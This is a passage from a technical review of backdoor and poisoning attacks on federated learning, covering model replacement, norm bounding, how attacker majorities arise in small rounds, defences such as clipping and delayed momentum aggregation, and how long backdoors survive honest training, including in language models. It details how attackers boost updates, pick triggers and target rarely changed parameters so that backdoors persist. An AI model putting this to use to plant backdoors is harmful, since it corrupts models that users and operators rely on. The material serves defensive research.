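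In the single-appearance tests, one attacker took part in one round. The attack success rate rose at once to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. An attacker that poisoned only its training data and sent an ordinary update failed to implant the backdoor in one appearance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested attackers who could return. Controlling eight of the Reddit users (0.01%) was enough for an average attack success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. A uniform draw would select one of those eight about once in 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more participants for a similar effect, although the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of users, or about 2,000, in another.

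Bagdasaryan and colleagues report, without showing the curves, that the number of clients per round did not affect model replacement, while data poisoning became much weaker in larger rounds. The data poisoning result is consistent with dilution, in which a fixed number of attackers makes up a smaller share of a larger round.

Larger rounds favour model replacement because the attacker needs only one client in a round, and a larger round is more likely to include one. An operator who enlarges the rounds to dilute a malicious update gives this attacker more opportunities without making each one less effective.

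The attacker has to know $n$ and $\eta$, or find the multiplier over several appearances by raising it a little each time and checking whether the backdoor works. It also has to coordinate its phones, because if two are in the same round and each sends the full boosted update, the model moves twice as far as intended and overshoots $w^*$. With 1,000 phones, two or more are in the same round in only 0.04% of rounds of 300, but in 9% of rounds of 5,000. Bagdasaryan et al. and Sun et al. both assume that attackers in the same round divide the update among themselves.

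### With a limit on the length of updates

Norm bounding takes away the multiplier. If no update can be longer than $\tau$, then $m$ compromised clients in a round can together add a vector of length at most $m\tau$, which they reach when they all push in the same direction. After averaging, they move the model by at most

$$\eta \, \tau \, \frac{m}{n}$$

The attacker's power now depends on its share of the round, which averages $M$. Whatever the round size, the attacker can therefore push the model by at most $\eta\tau M$ per round on average, or $\eta\tau MT$ over $T$ rounds. With a server rate of 1, the attacker with 0.01% of the pool can push the model by at most $0.3\tau$ on average over 3,000 rounds. A single round in which every client sent a maximum-length update in the same direction would move the model more than three times as far.

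This limits the size of the direct push but not necessarily its harm, because a short step in a well-chosen direction can do more damage than a long one in a random direction. Honest clients start the next round from the shifted model, and their updates may reverse the shift or leave it in place.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 30 clients per round, one of them always an attacker. When they limited the length of each update to 3, 5 or 10, the attacker could move the model by at most 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33 per round, respectively. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. It also stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. With 300 clients per round, a single attacker under the same limit could move the model by only 0.01. But if 3.3% of the clients in the round were still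 compromised, there would be about ten attackers, and together they could again move it by 0.1.

The formula helps explain a result that Shejwalkar and colleagues obtained for untargeted poisoning. With 1% of the pool compromised, they found that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on the damage, except that model poisoning against a plain average did more damage in larger rounds. They attribute the general lack of effect to the expected percentage of attackers, which stays at $M$ as the round grows. Against a plain average, however, their attacker multiplies its update by an arbitrarily large number, such as $10^{20}$, and one such update prevents any further learning. The damage then depends only on whether the server selects a compromised client, which is more likely in a larger round.

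Under norm bounding, the attack's effect depends mostly on the attacker's average share of a round, because the attacker's push is proportional to its share. Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum can discard a few bad updates almost completely but fail when there are too many, so their safety depends on how often a round contains an unusually large number of attackers. With 1% of the pool compromised and 50 clients per round, a size typical of Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations, attackers fill at least 10% of the places only about once in 7,000 rounds. Finding no effect at 1% therefore does not show that round size is harmless when attackers hold a fifth of the pool.

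### Rounds with a majority of attackers

Robust aggregation assumes that most of the updates the server receives in a round are honest. If attackers send half or more of them, they can make their updates agree with one another as closely as honest ones do, and the server cannot tell which group is honest. Random client selection can produce such a round even when attackers are a clear minority of the pool.

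Take 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and let the server select 10 per round. The average round contains two attackers. The chance of at least six, a strict majority, is

$$\sum_{j=6}^{10} \binom{20}{j}\binom{80}{10-j} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.0039$$

That is about 0.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that it happens at least once is $1 - 0.9961^{1000}$, or about 98%. An even split is enough to defeat the rule, and five or more attackers appear in about 2.5% of rounds. If the operator sets the rule to tolerate only two attackers, the average number, the number of attackers exceeds that limit in nearly a third of rounds.

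In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues worked out how large a round must be to avoid this. "Byzantine" clients are those that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Most earlier proofs of robustness assumed that all clients take part in every round. Allouah and colleagues point out that one earlier analysis included client selection but assumed that attackers make up less than a third of every round, which random selection does not guarantee.

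In the simplest example, the server selects one client per round, so a compromised client controls the whole update when it is selected. Training is safe only if the server never picks a compromised client. The chance of that over $T$ rounds is $(1-M)^T$, where $M$ is the fraction of the pool that is compromised. With 0.1% of the pool compromised and 5,000 rounds, the chance is less than 1%.

### How large a round has to be

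For larger rounds, let the rule tolerate up to $b$ attackers, with $b$ less than half of $n$, and write $q = b/n$ for the tolerated share. The server needs to stay within that number in every one of the $T$ rounds. How fast the risk falls as rounds grow depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a share $q$ in a pool whose true share is $M$, it is

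$$D(q, M) = q \ln\frac{q}{M} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-M}$$

It is zero when $q = M$ and grows as the tolerated share moves away from the true one. A standard bound says that the chance of a round with a share of $q$ or more is at most $e^{-nD(q,M)}$. Over $T$ rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is at most $T$ times as large. If the operator accepts a total risk of $\epsilon$, it is enough to have $Te^{-nD(q,M)} \leq \epsilon$. Solving for $n$ gives the condition of Allouah and colleagues:

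$$n \geq \frac{\ln(T/\epsilon)}{D(q, M)}$$

If the result exceeds the pool, the server can simply select everyone.

For 5,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the numerator is $\ln(500{,}000) \approx 13.12$. If 0.1% of the pool is compromised and the rule tolerates 5%, the divergence is about 0.148 and the condition requires 89 clients per round. If 20% is compromised and the rule tolerates 40%, the divergence is about 0.105 and the condition requires 126 clients. The two results are close even though the second attacker has 200 times as many devices, because the requirement depends on the gap between the true and tolerated shares, and the second rule tolerates eight times as large a share.

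The number of rounds has little effect because the formula depends only on its logarithm. Training for 50,000 rounds instead of 5,000 would raise the requirement in the first case from 89 clients to 105. The condition is also cautious, so an operator could use fewer clients per round than the formula suggests. With 60 clients per round, a rule that tolerates three attackers, and 0.1% of the pool compromised, the exact probability of exceeding the limit even once in 5,000 rounds is about 0.2%.

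Larger rounds have a second benefit. Because the share of attackers varies less, the operator can set a lower tolerance, and the rule discards fewer honest updates. Under the condition of Allouah and colleagues, these are the smallest tolerances for 5,000 rounds at 99% confidence:

| Round size | Attackers to tolerate if 0.1% of the pool is compromised | Attackers to tolerate if 20% of the pool is compromised |
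|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 43 (43%) |
| 300 | 7 (2.3%) | 98 (33%) |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 268 (27%) |
| 5,000 | 21 (0.42%) | 1,148 (23%) |

The tolerance matters because it limits how good the model can become. Allouah and colleagues prove that some error remains however long training lasts, and that with a good aggregation rule it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{b}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

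Here $K$ is the number of training steps a client takes before sending its update, $\sigma^2$ measures the random noise in a client's gradients (the directions of steepest change in its loss), and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' data differ. Both kinds of variation make malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. Taking more local steps averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the differences between clients' data.

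As each round includes more clients, $b/n$ falls towards $M$ but cannot go below it. Allouah and colleagues call the result a diminishing return, because past a certain round size, adding clients no longer improves the order of magnitude of the remaining error. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them compromised, and 500 rounds, they find that selecting about 20% of the clients per round is enough to reach this point. Federated learning without attackers has no such threshold, and larger rounds keep speeding it up.

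The threshold is much higher for an attacker who controls a small share of the pool. One term in their formula for it is $3/M$, so for 0.1% of the pool and 5,000 rounds it is about 43,500 clients per round, more than any published deployment uses. In the table, going from 1,000 to 5,000 clients per round lowers the tolerated share only from 27% to 23% when 20% of the pool is compromised, but by more than half when 0.1% is. In the 0.1% case, however, the remaining error is already small because the tolerated share is below 1%.

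Allouah and colleagues tested the lower end of the range on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. They trained for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and averaged each update with its nearest neighbours before applying trimmed mean. Training failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients per round. Their formula for the round size that guarantees some workable tolerance gives 57 clients in this setting, about twice as many as training needed. They also prove a bound in the other direction, but it is loose, putting the chance of an excess of attackers above 1% only for rounds of up to about three clients.

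Allouah and colleagues also ran tests in which 15 of 150 clients were malicious. The formula gave 26 clients per round for 500 rounds on FEMNIST and 29 for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, and they trained with those numbers against four known attacks. Each round included about a fifth of all clients. In a large production pool, samples of the same size would be a tiny fraction of the clients, because the number required depends on the attacker's share and hardly at all on the size of the pool.

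### Clipping changes in the gradient

A server can avoid attacker majorities by making rounds larger, or it can accept that they will occur and limit the damage. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that provably copes with rounds in which every selected client is malicious, even when the server selects only one client at a time.

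The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient for the whole population. In most rounds, each selected client sends only the difference between its gradient at the current model and its gradient at the previous one. The server clips each difference to a maximum length, combines the clipped differences with a robust rule, and adds the result to its estimate. It then uses the new estimate to update the model.

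Malinovsky and colleagues set the maximum length at $2L$ times the distance the model moved in its last step. The constant $L$ comes from an assumption called smoothness, which says that a client's gradient cannot change by more than $L$ times the distance the model has moved. An honest client that sends its difference uncompressed therefore never reaches the limit and is not clipped. Malicious clients can distort the estimate only by a similar amount, which shrinks as training settles and the steps get shorter. Under ordinary norm bounding with a fixed $\tau$, the limit stays the same throughout training.

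The small distortions could still add up over many rounds, so the server occasionally rebuilds its estimate. In each round, with a small probability, it selects a larger group of clients and asks for their full gradients, computed on all their data. This group has to be large enough that attackers stay within the tolerated share even if the server selects all of them. With 1,000 compromised phones and a tolerance of 10%, the group needs at least 10,000 phones.

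These occasional large rounds take a lot of computation. If they are made rarer, the theory permits only shorter steps, so training takes longer. The bound on the remaining error also grows, because the probability of a large round is in its denominator. Allouah and colleagues object that this probability has to be very low for the total computation to match that of ordinary training, especially when clients hold a lot of data. The guaranteed error can then become very large in practice. They describe the method as requiring all clients in those rounds, but Malinovsky and colleagues require only a large enough group.

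Malinovsky and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simple classification task with 15 honest and 5 malicious clients, from which the server selected four per round. They designed an attack called shift-back, in which the malicious clients behave honestly until they form a majority of the sampled clients, then send an update that points from the current model back to the starting point. Attackers have a strict majority in about 3% of rounds. Those rounds were enough to keep the unclipped version stuck near its starting point, while the clipped version converged to the correct solution.

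The method in this form is poorly suited to neural networks because it relies on sending gradient differences, which tends to work badly for them. Malinovsky and colleagues therefore offer a simplified version, for which they have no proof, that can be added to other robust methods. It compares each update with the server's previous aggregate and uses only the clipped difference. They tested it on handwritten digits with 20 clients, five of them malicious, and none of the robust rules withstood the shift-back attack without clipping.

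### Keeping the updates of absent clients

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, avoid majorities of attackers by aggregating vectors from all clients in the pool, including those not selected that round. The server stores each client's momentum, a running average of its past gradients. When it selects a client, it replaces that client's stored momentum with a fresh one. It then applies the robust rule to all the stored vectors.

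Even when attackers fill most of a round, they can refresh only their own vectors, so they remain a minority of everything the server combines. Otsuka and colleagues shrink every stored vector slightly each round before adding new information, which gives old gradients less weight and reduces the random variation from client selection.

The experiments used 25 clients, five of them malicious, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. In the main comparison, each client joined each round independently with probability 50% on the digits and 10% on CIFAR-10. At 10%, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 7% of rounds, and standard methods with robust aggregation rules collapsed within the first pass through the data. At 50%, attackers outnumber honest clients in only about one round in 2,200, and the same methods lasted until the third or fourth pass. Delayed momentum aggregation reached the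 highest final accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules.

The simplified version of Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping method also withstood the attack but was less accurate. Otsuka and colleagues found that it had the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared even without attackers, because clipping distorted honest updates. Malinovsky and colleagues had seen no such loss on their digits task. The simplified version no longer guarantees that honest differences stay under the clipping limit, so its performance depends on how well the limit is tuned.

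Delayed momentum aggregation keeps the attackers' share of the aggregate at $M$ in every round. They never get a majority, but they are also never absent, because the server keeps using their last vectors when it does not select them. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested attacks designed to exploit the stored vectors.

Otsuka and colleagues work through a simplified case with a typical aggregation rule, in which the guarantee requires the compromised fraction of clients to be below $1/600$ divided by the share of clients left out of a round. With 10% participation, the limit is about 0.19%, roughly a hundredth of the 20% they tested in their experiments. An attacker who controls 0.01% of a phone pool would be within the limit.

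For phones, the storage is a more serious problem. A model with one million parameters, at four bytes each, needs four megabytes per client, or 40 terabytes for 10 million phones. More than 90% of those vectors would also be useless, because 3,000 rounds of 300 clients reach at most 900,000 phones and the rest would never replace their initial vectors. The proof assumes that every client takes part in the first round, which a phone network cannot arrange. The server would also have to recognise each returning phone and see its individual vector, but secure aggregation is meant to hide individual vectors from the server.

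### Majorities in production-sized rounds

These remedies address a problem that comes mainly from small rounds. With 20% of a large pool compromised and 300 clients per round, the chance that attackers fill half the places in a round is below one in $10^{29}$. With 0.1% compromised, it is below one in $10^{350}$, and the chance that they fill even 5% of the places, which a cautious operator might set as the tolerance, is below one in $10^{19}$. Google's current minimum of 6,500 phones per round lowers these chances further. With rounds of that size and 0.1% of the pool compromised, a rule that tolerates 24 attackers meets the condition of Allouah and colleagues for 5,000 rounds.

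The calculation assumes that every phone has the same chance of selection. If the attacker's phones were available four times as often as the others, their expected share of a round would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%, but the chance of a 5% share in a round of 300 would still be less than one in ten billion.

Poisoning is harder to defend against in a small language group at a quiet hour. Suppose 1,000 compromised phones are always connected in the European Portuguese pool of 830,000, at a time when only a twentieth of the honest phones are. The attacker then has about 2.4% of the connected phones, 24 times the 0.1% assumed when setting the tolerance. A rule that allows for only 24 attackers in a round of 6,500 would face more than 150. The attacker would still be far short of a majority, since filling half the places on average would take about 41,000 connected phones.

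## How honest training wears a backdoor away

In rounds without an attacker, honest clients keep training from the parameters it altered, and their updates usually weaken the backdoor a little more each round. How quickly the backdoor fades determines whether these rounds protect the model. If it disappears before the server selects another compromised phone, the attacker has to implant it again from scratch, but if it has hardly faded, the attacker can be absent for many rounds without losing much progress.

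### Measuring how long a backdoor lasts

The usual measure is the lifespan, which Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, define formally. Let $s_t$ be the attack success rate after round $t$, $t_0$ the last round in which the attacker poisoned the model, and $\gamma$ a threshold. With a slight change of letters, the $\gamma$-lifespan is

$$L(\gamma) = \max\{t : s_t > \gamma\} - t_0$$

A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the success rate exceeds a given threshold. Suppose the attacker's last update enters in round 100. The success rate stays above 80% until round 110 and above 50% until round 120. It then dips to 45%, returns to 55% until round 140, and stays below 50% after that. The 80%-lifespan is 10 rounds and the 50%-lifespan is 40.

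Other papers, including *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026), stop counting when the success rate first falls below the threshold, which would give about 20 rounds instead of 40. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes this rule in words, but its formula uses the last round above the threshold. The two rules agree only if the success rate never rises back above the threshold after its first fall.

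The threshold's effect on a backdoor's measured lifespan depends on how steeply the success rate falls. In a next-word predictor that Zhang and colleagues trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24, so a threshold near zero would have roughly doubled its measured lifespan. For one long-lasting image backdoor that Dai and Li report, lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% adds only 14 rounds, from 1,106 to 1,120.

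The choice of $t_0$ can also change the measured lifespan. Under random selection, the server may last select one of the attacker's phones in round 100, even though the attacker is ready to poison until round 110. Counting from round 110 instead of round 100 would cut the 50%-lifespan in the example from 40 to 30. The gap can be longer for the earlier attacker with 1,000 phones in a pool of 10 million, which appears in 3% of rounds when the server selects 300 phones per round. Its last appearance comes on average about 33 rounds before the end of a long attack window.

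Stopping later also changes the backdoor itself, because a longer attack implants it more firmly. Zhang and colleagues selected 10 of 8,000 devices per round, made sure that one of them was compromised throughout the attack, and limited the length of updates. These are the 50%-lifespans of their ordinary backdoor, in rounds, for three groups of trigger sentences:

| Attack rounds in a row | "People in [place] are" | "[Skin colour] people are" | "Roads in [place] are" |
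|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 |

Extending the attack from 40 rounds to 100 lengthened the backdoor's lifespan five to nine times, but the longer attacks also delivered more poison. In image tests for *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) spread the same total number of altered pixels over 14 rounds instead of four. The backdoor still lasted longer, though the attacker also sent 14 boosted updates instead of four.

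Liu and colleagues avoid the threshold by reporting the success rate a fixed number of rounds after the attack. They tested an older method that splits the trigger pattern among four clients. After 120 rounds, its success rate was 65% on handwritten digits, 71% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on traffic signs. At that point, the first two backdoors would qualify as still working under a 50% threshold, but only the CIFAR-10 backdoor would under a 70% threshold.

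### One appearance, followed for 95 rounds

In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues where the attacker appeared only once, a single boosted update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The rate then declined gradually over 95 rounds with no attacker present.

The speed of the decline depended on the backdoor. For images, the attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues hypothesize that green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures, and that honest updates are therefore more likely to overwrite the green-car backdoor.

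The comparison uses few images. CIFAR-10 contains 30 suitable green cars and 12 cars with striped walls behind them, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs for each backdoor. They gave only the attacker training images with the backdoor feature. They say the attack still works if honest clients have similar images, but the model loses the backdoor faster.

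For next-word prediction, the attacker chose the beginning of a sentence and the word that should follow. Backdoors faded sooner if the beginning was common or the final word was rare. "Like driving Jeep" has both weaknesses but stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues again hypothesize that a common beginning probably occurs in honest clients' text, and training on that text then overwrites the backdoor, while an unusual beginning with a common ending gives the network a distinctive signal to overfit.

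Twenty rounds is a short life, but it would bridge nearly half the gaps between appearances of the attacker with 1,000 phones.

The image backdoors' success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again without any help from the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker trained with a low learning rate and so found a backdoored model very close to the current one, though most other nearby models lacked the backdoor. Honest clients took larger steps, which moved the model to one without the backdoor. But the attack had already shifted the model in the backdoor's direction, so later training often led back to a model that had it.

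The word backdoors showed no such dip. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of that model's parameters. Each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own text, so if a trigger used rare words, most honest updates did not change their embeddings.

### What removes the backdoor

Honest data can contradict the backdoor directly. If the attacker teaches the model that striped-wall cars are birds, every correctly labelled car on an honest phone trains the model against that association. Dai and Li tested this by replacing the model in round 3,000 with one that had the striped-wall backdoor, then changing what the honest clients trained on. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed all other car images, and faded faster when they removed bird images. Removing any other class made very little difference.

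The result for birds means honest clients also help keep the backdoor in place. Their bird images keep training the model to recognise birds, and Dai and Li argue that this reintroduces part of what the attacker taught. They also found that the backdoor faded sooner when the attacker filled more of each training batch with poisoned images. With too few correctly labelled images in the batch, the model never learned to tell cars in front of striped walls from ordinary ones, so training on ordinary cars undid the attack more easily.

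Zhang and colleagues' text and image tests fit this explanation. After 80 rounds of attack, a backdoor with a three-word trigger lasted 78 rounds, while one triggered by a single common word lasted 32. In the image tests, the attacker relabelled pictures of one class as another. The ordinary backdoor lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, even though the attack on CIFAR-100 was shorter. Each honest device in the CIFAR-100 test held fewer images of the attacked class, so it had less data to correct the model with.

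Honest training can also erase a backdoor when no honest client holds anything like the trigger. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a model whose backdoor works only if one parameter has a certain positive value. If the main task uses the same parameter, some honest client will eventually lower it for unrelated reasons, which disables the backdoor. Every further round lowers the chance that the value is still intact. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier task when its training no longer includes examples of it.

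To separate this effect from that of honest data that contradicts the backdoor, an experiment has to keep the honest data constant and change only which parameters hold the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did this by restricting the attack to parameters that honest clients seldom change. For the trigger sentences about skin colour, the backdoor lasted 70 rounds after 40 rounds of attack, compared with 17 without the restriction.

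Clipping and noise work against the backdoor differently, and clipping acts mostly when the attacker implants it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the trigger "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update of length 53. Changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" lowered the length to 27, while changing "delicious" to the rarer "palatable" raised it to 90. The sentences whose backdoors last longest therefore also need updates that fit most easily under a clipping limit. With a limit of 15 and 1,000 clients per round, five of the ten sentences they tried needed updates that were too long.

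Liu and colleagues found that a lower limit also made the backdoor less successful in the rounds after the attack, with almost no effect on the main task. A backdoor that starts out weaker stops working after less erosion from honest training.

The server adds noise in every round, so the noise keeps weakening the backdoor after the attacker has left. Honest clients' data repair the damage noise does to the main task, but not the damage it does to the backdoor. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, a little noise cut the lifespan of the ordinary backdoor from 17 rounds to 13, and that of the backdoor in rarely changed parameters from 70 rounds to 41. Their explanation is that honest updates already disturb an ordinary backdoor so much that a little noise makes little difference, whereas they barely disturb the rarely changed parameters. Dai and Li saw the lifespan of their own attack fall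 from 661 rounds to 150 when the server used weak noise as well as clipping.

Zhang and colleagues say they added much less noise than differential privacy uses. Gboard adds enough for a formal privacy guarantee, so noise may erode backdoors faster there than in these simulations. But Google averages over thousands of phones per round, which reduces the noise relative to the combined honest update.

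### Learning rate and stage of training

Larger steps by honest clients should move the model away from the attacker's changes faster. The evidence is mostly indirect, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not vary the honest clients' learning rate by itself. In their image tests, honest clients trained at a rate of 0.1, while the attacker started at 0.05 and cut its rate tenfold every two passes through its data. They say this slower training made the backdoor last longer but also caused the early dip. They contrast it with a rival attack that raised the attacker's learning rate, in which, by their account, the attacker had to take part in every round to keep the backdoor working.

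A comparison by Dai and Li comes closer to isolating the effect of the honest clients' steps. They tested two attacks under plain federated averaging and under FedProx, a variant that penalises a client for moving far from the model it received, using three divisions of the data among clients. The backdoor lasted longer under FedProx in five of the six comparisons. The largest proportional increase was from 112 rounds to 472, and the exception was a fall from 230 to 187. Smaller honest steps would explain the pattern, although FedProx may also have changed how well the attacker implanted its backdoor.

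A low server learning rate shrinks the effect of every honest update, but an attacker who replaces the model scales up its own update to compensate. A low rate should therefore make the backdoor fade more slowly without making it weaker at the start, unless norm bounding prevents the scaling. Backdoor lifespans from experiments with different server learning rates are thus not directly comparable.

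Honest updates also shrink as training converges. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor for 10,000 rounds and implanted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor at different points. The model quickly lost the backdoor if it was implanted in the very early rounds, but tended to keep it for a long time if it was implanted after round 1,000. Early in training, the model learns the same basic patterns from all clients, so their updates point the same way and the average is large. Later, each client's update mostly reflects peculiarities of its own data, which largely cancel out in the average.

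Liu and colleagues confirmed the effect on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, where attacks before convergence had lower success both immediately and in later rounds. An attacker under random selection can't choose when it takes part, but this is a small disadvantage if the early phase is short. In a run like the one of 10,000 rounds, nine tenths of its appearances would come after round 1,000.

Outside federated learning, *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) found that backdoors implanted while a model trained from scratch usually survived further clean training for longer than those added during later fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the federated result, but the poisoned examples in that study were part of the data throughout the initial training. A federated attacker who appears once in an early round leaves nothing behind to reinforce the backdoor.

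### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent attack papers report backdoors that last much longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), compromised clients could take part in the first 400 rounds, and only honest clients trained after that. Older backdoors declined gradually, while the paper's attack stayed effective for over 1,000 rounds. *SPA* (2025) used three compromised clients, which the server selected at random between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. Training stopped at round 3,000, so the experiment could not have shown the backdoor lasting much longer.

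Dai and Li expect catastrophic forgetting to erase every backdoor eventually, however strong the attacker. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, gives reason to doubt this. It found that the backdoor's success after the attack could settle at a lower level that was still useful to an attacker, and that averaging honest updates did not remove the backdoor by itself. A backdoor may stop fading once the model has nearly stopped changing.

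*Your Neighbors Know* (2026) measured backdoor erosion in decentralised learning, where devices exchange models with their neighbours instead of through a server. A single attacker stopped in round 100 and resumed in round 180. The backdoor's average success rate fell by only 30 percentage points in between and recovered quickly once the attacker returned.

Federated fine-tuning of language models could favour the attacker, since it starts from a model that has already learned the common patterns. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar setup in 2022 with GPT-2, a 120-million-parameter language model. They attacked from the first round, when the model's accuracy was already 28.7%, so it must have been trained beforehand. After the attack ended, the backdoor's success rate stayed much higher than in a smaller recurrent network that they attacked from round 2,000. They conclude that backdoors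 are harder to erase from models with large capacity.

The comparison changes the architecture, the prior training and the starting round along with the size, so it can't show that size was the reason. Dai and Li found the opposite effect of size for two older attacks on image models. When they replaced an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one, the 40%-lifespan dropped from 215 rounds to 13 for an ordinary backdoor and from 221 to 7 for the backdoor in rarely changed parameters.

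*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) measured how well backdoors in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models survived several stages of ordinary fine-tuning. Simple backdoors weakened, but an attack designed to last kept over 99% of its effect. Clean fine-tuning can therefore fail to remove a backdoor. The tests did not involve a server averaging clients' updates, so they do not show how many federated rounds a backdoor would last.

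A short fine-tuning run leaves honest clients less time to erase a backdoor, but it also gives the attacker fewer chances to be sampled. Over 100 rounds, the attacker with 1,000 phones still has a 95% chance that at least one of them is sampled. A backdoor that lasts 100 rounds would then remain in the finished model no matter which round it was planted in.

### A simple model of implanting against erosion

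This illustration uses invented half-lives to show how a backdoor fades after the attacker is sampled. Suppose that each time the attacker is sampled, it brings the backdoor to full strength, as a boosted update can when the server uses a plain average, and that this strength then halves every $h$ rounds. If the attacker is next sampled after $T$ rounds, a share $2^{-T/h}$ of the full strength remains.

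With a half-life of 20 rounds and a fixed gap of 34, the average wait for the attacker with 1,000 phones, the attacker finds $2^{-34/20}$, or 31%, still there. Under random selection the gaps vary. Let $p$ be the chance that the attacker appears in a round, here 2.96%, and let $r = 2^{-1/h}$ be the share that survives one round. The average share left at the next appearance is

$$E\left[2^{-T/h}\right] = \frac{pr}{1-(1-p)r}$$

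which comes to 46%. It is higher than 31% because short gaps help the attacker more than long gaps hurt it. A gap of 5 rounds leaves 84% and a gap of 100 leaves 3%, and no gap can leave less than nothing.

Random selection therefore appears better for the attacker than a fixed schedule only when the backdoor is measured at the moment the attacker returns. The attacker does not choose which round's model users receive. Averaged over all rounds, the backdoor's strength is 60% with fixed gaps and 47% with random ones, because long gaps take up more of the training than short ones.

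With a half-life of 500 rounds, fixed and random gaps give almost the same result. The attacker finds 95% of the backdoor left after a fixed gap of 34 rounds and 96% on average after random gaps. To get the same 96% with a half-life of 20 rounds, the attacker would have to appear in three quarters of all rounds, which takes about 46,000 phones instead of 1,000. With the 500-round half-life, an attacker could also use just 39 phones. It would wait about 855 rounds between appearances and still find 46% left on average, but there is a 3% chance that the server would never select any of its phones in a run of 3,000 rounds.

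Under norm bounding, one appearance adds only a small push, so the calculation is different. If pushes add up and all fade at the same rate, the backdoor's long-run average strength, counted in single pushes, is $Mn/(1-r)$. For the attacker with 1,000 phones, this is 0.9 pushes with a half-life of 20 rounds and 22 with a half-life of 500. Under these assumptions, making a backdoor last 25 times as long raises its average strength about as much as having 25 times as many phones.

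A backdoor's success rate doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to its strength. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so a backdoor can lose half its strength while its success rate stays near 100%, then fail abruptly when the correct class scores higher than the attacker's.

Seddik and colleagues start with the abrupt case, in which a backdoor either works or does not. In their setup, a single trainer performs each step, with no averaging. The backdoor works until more than $\pi$ honest steps in a row have passed, where $\pi$ is its lifespan, and any malicious step restarts the count.

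In the best case for the attacker, honest steps never undo a partly implanted backdoor, and after a loss one malicious step restores it. With $q = 1 - p$ as the chance of an honest step, their result for the long-run share of time in which the backdoor works simplifies to

$$1 - q^{\pi+1}$$

This is the chance that at least one of the last $\pi + 1$ steps was malicious. If the same rule held for federated rounds, the attacker with 1,000 phones would have a working backdoor 30% of the time if the backdoor's lifespan were 11 rounds, and 95% of the time if it were 100.

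In the worst case for the attacker, implanting the backdoor takes several malicious steps in a row, and an honest step before then wipes out all progress. In Seddik and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, two malicious steps implanted a backdoor, which lasted for 27 honest steps. With those numbers and a 3% chance of the attacker appearing at each step, the backdoor would work 57% of the time in the best case and 4% in the worst. Their steps are not rounds of federated averaging, so these figures only show how much the result depends on whether partial progress survives.

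Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who took part in every other round of an 80-round stretch. The ordinary backdoor then lasted 11 rounds, compared with 17 after 40 consecutive rounds of attack. The honest rounds in between shortened the backdoor's lifespan by about a third, but they did not undo all of the attacker's progress. However, each gap in that test lasted only one round, while the attacker with 1,000 phones would face gaps of 34 rounds on average.

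## Backdoors placed where honest updates rarely reach

Honest training changes some parameters far more than others. An attacker who avoids the parameters that change most and builds the backdoor from the rest should lose less of it between the rounds in which the attacker is sampled. Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack does this by adding one line of code to an existing backdoor attack. An attacker can get a similar effect by choosing a trigger that honest clients' data almost never contain, because training on those data does little to remove the backdoor.

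The case for Neurotoxin rests on four claims:

- Honest updates are uneven, with most of their length in a few parameters.
- The pattern is stable, so the parameters that honest clients changed most recently are also the ones they will change most in later rounds.
- The other parameters can hold a backdoor.
- The backdoor keeps working while the rest of the network changes around it.

Zhang and colleagues base their claim of unevenness on earlier work on compressing gradients, which found that a few "heavy hitter" coordinates contain most of a gradient's length. The other claims depend more on the model, the trigger and how often the attacker appears.

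### How Neurotoxin works

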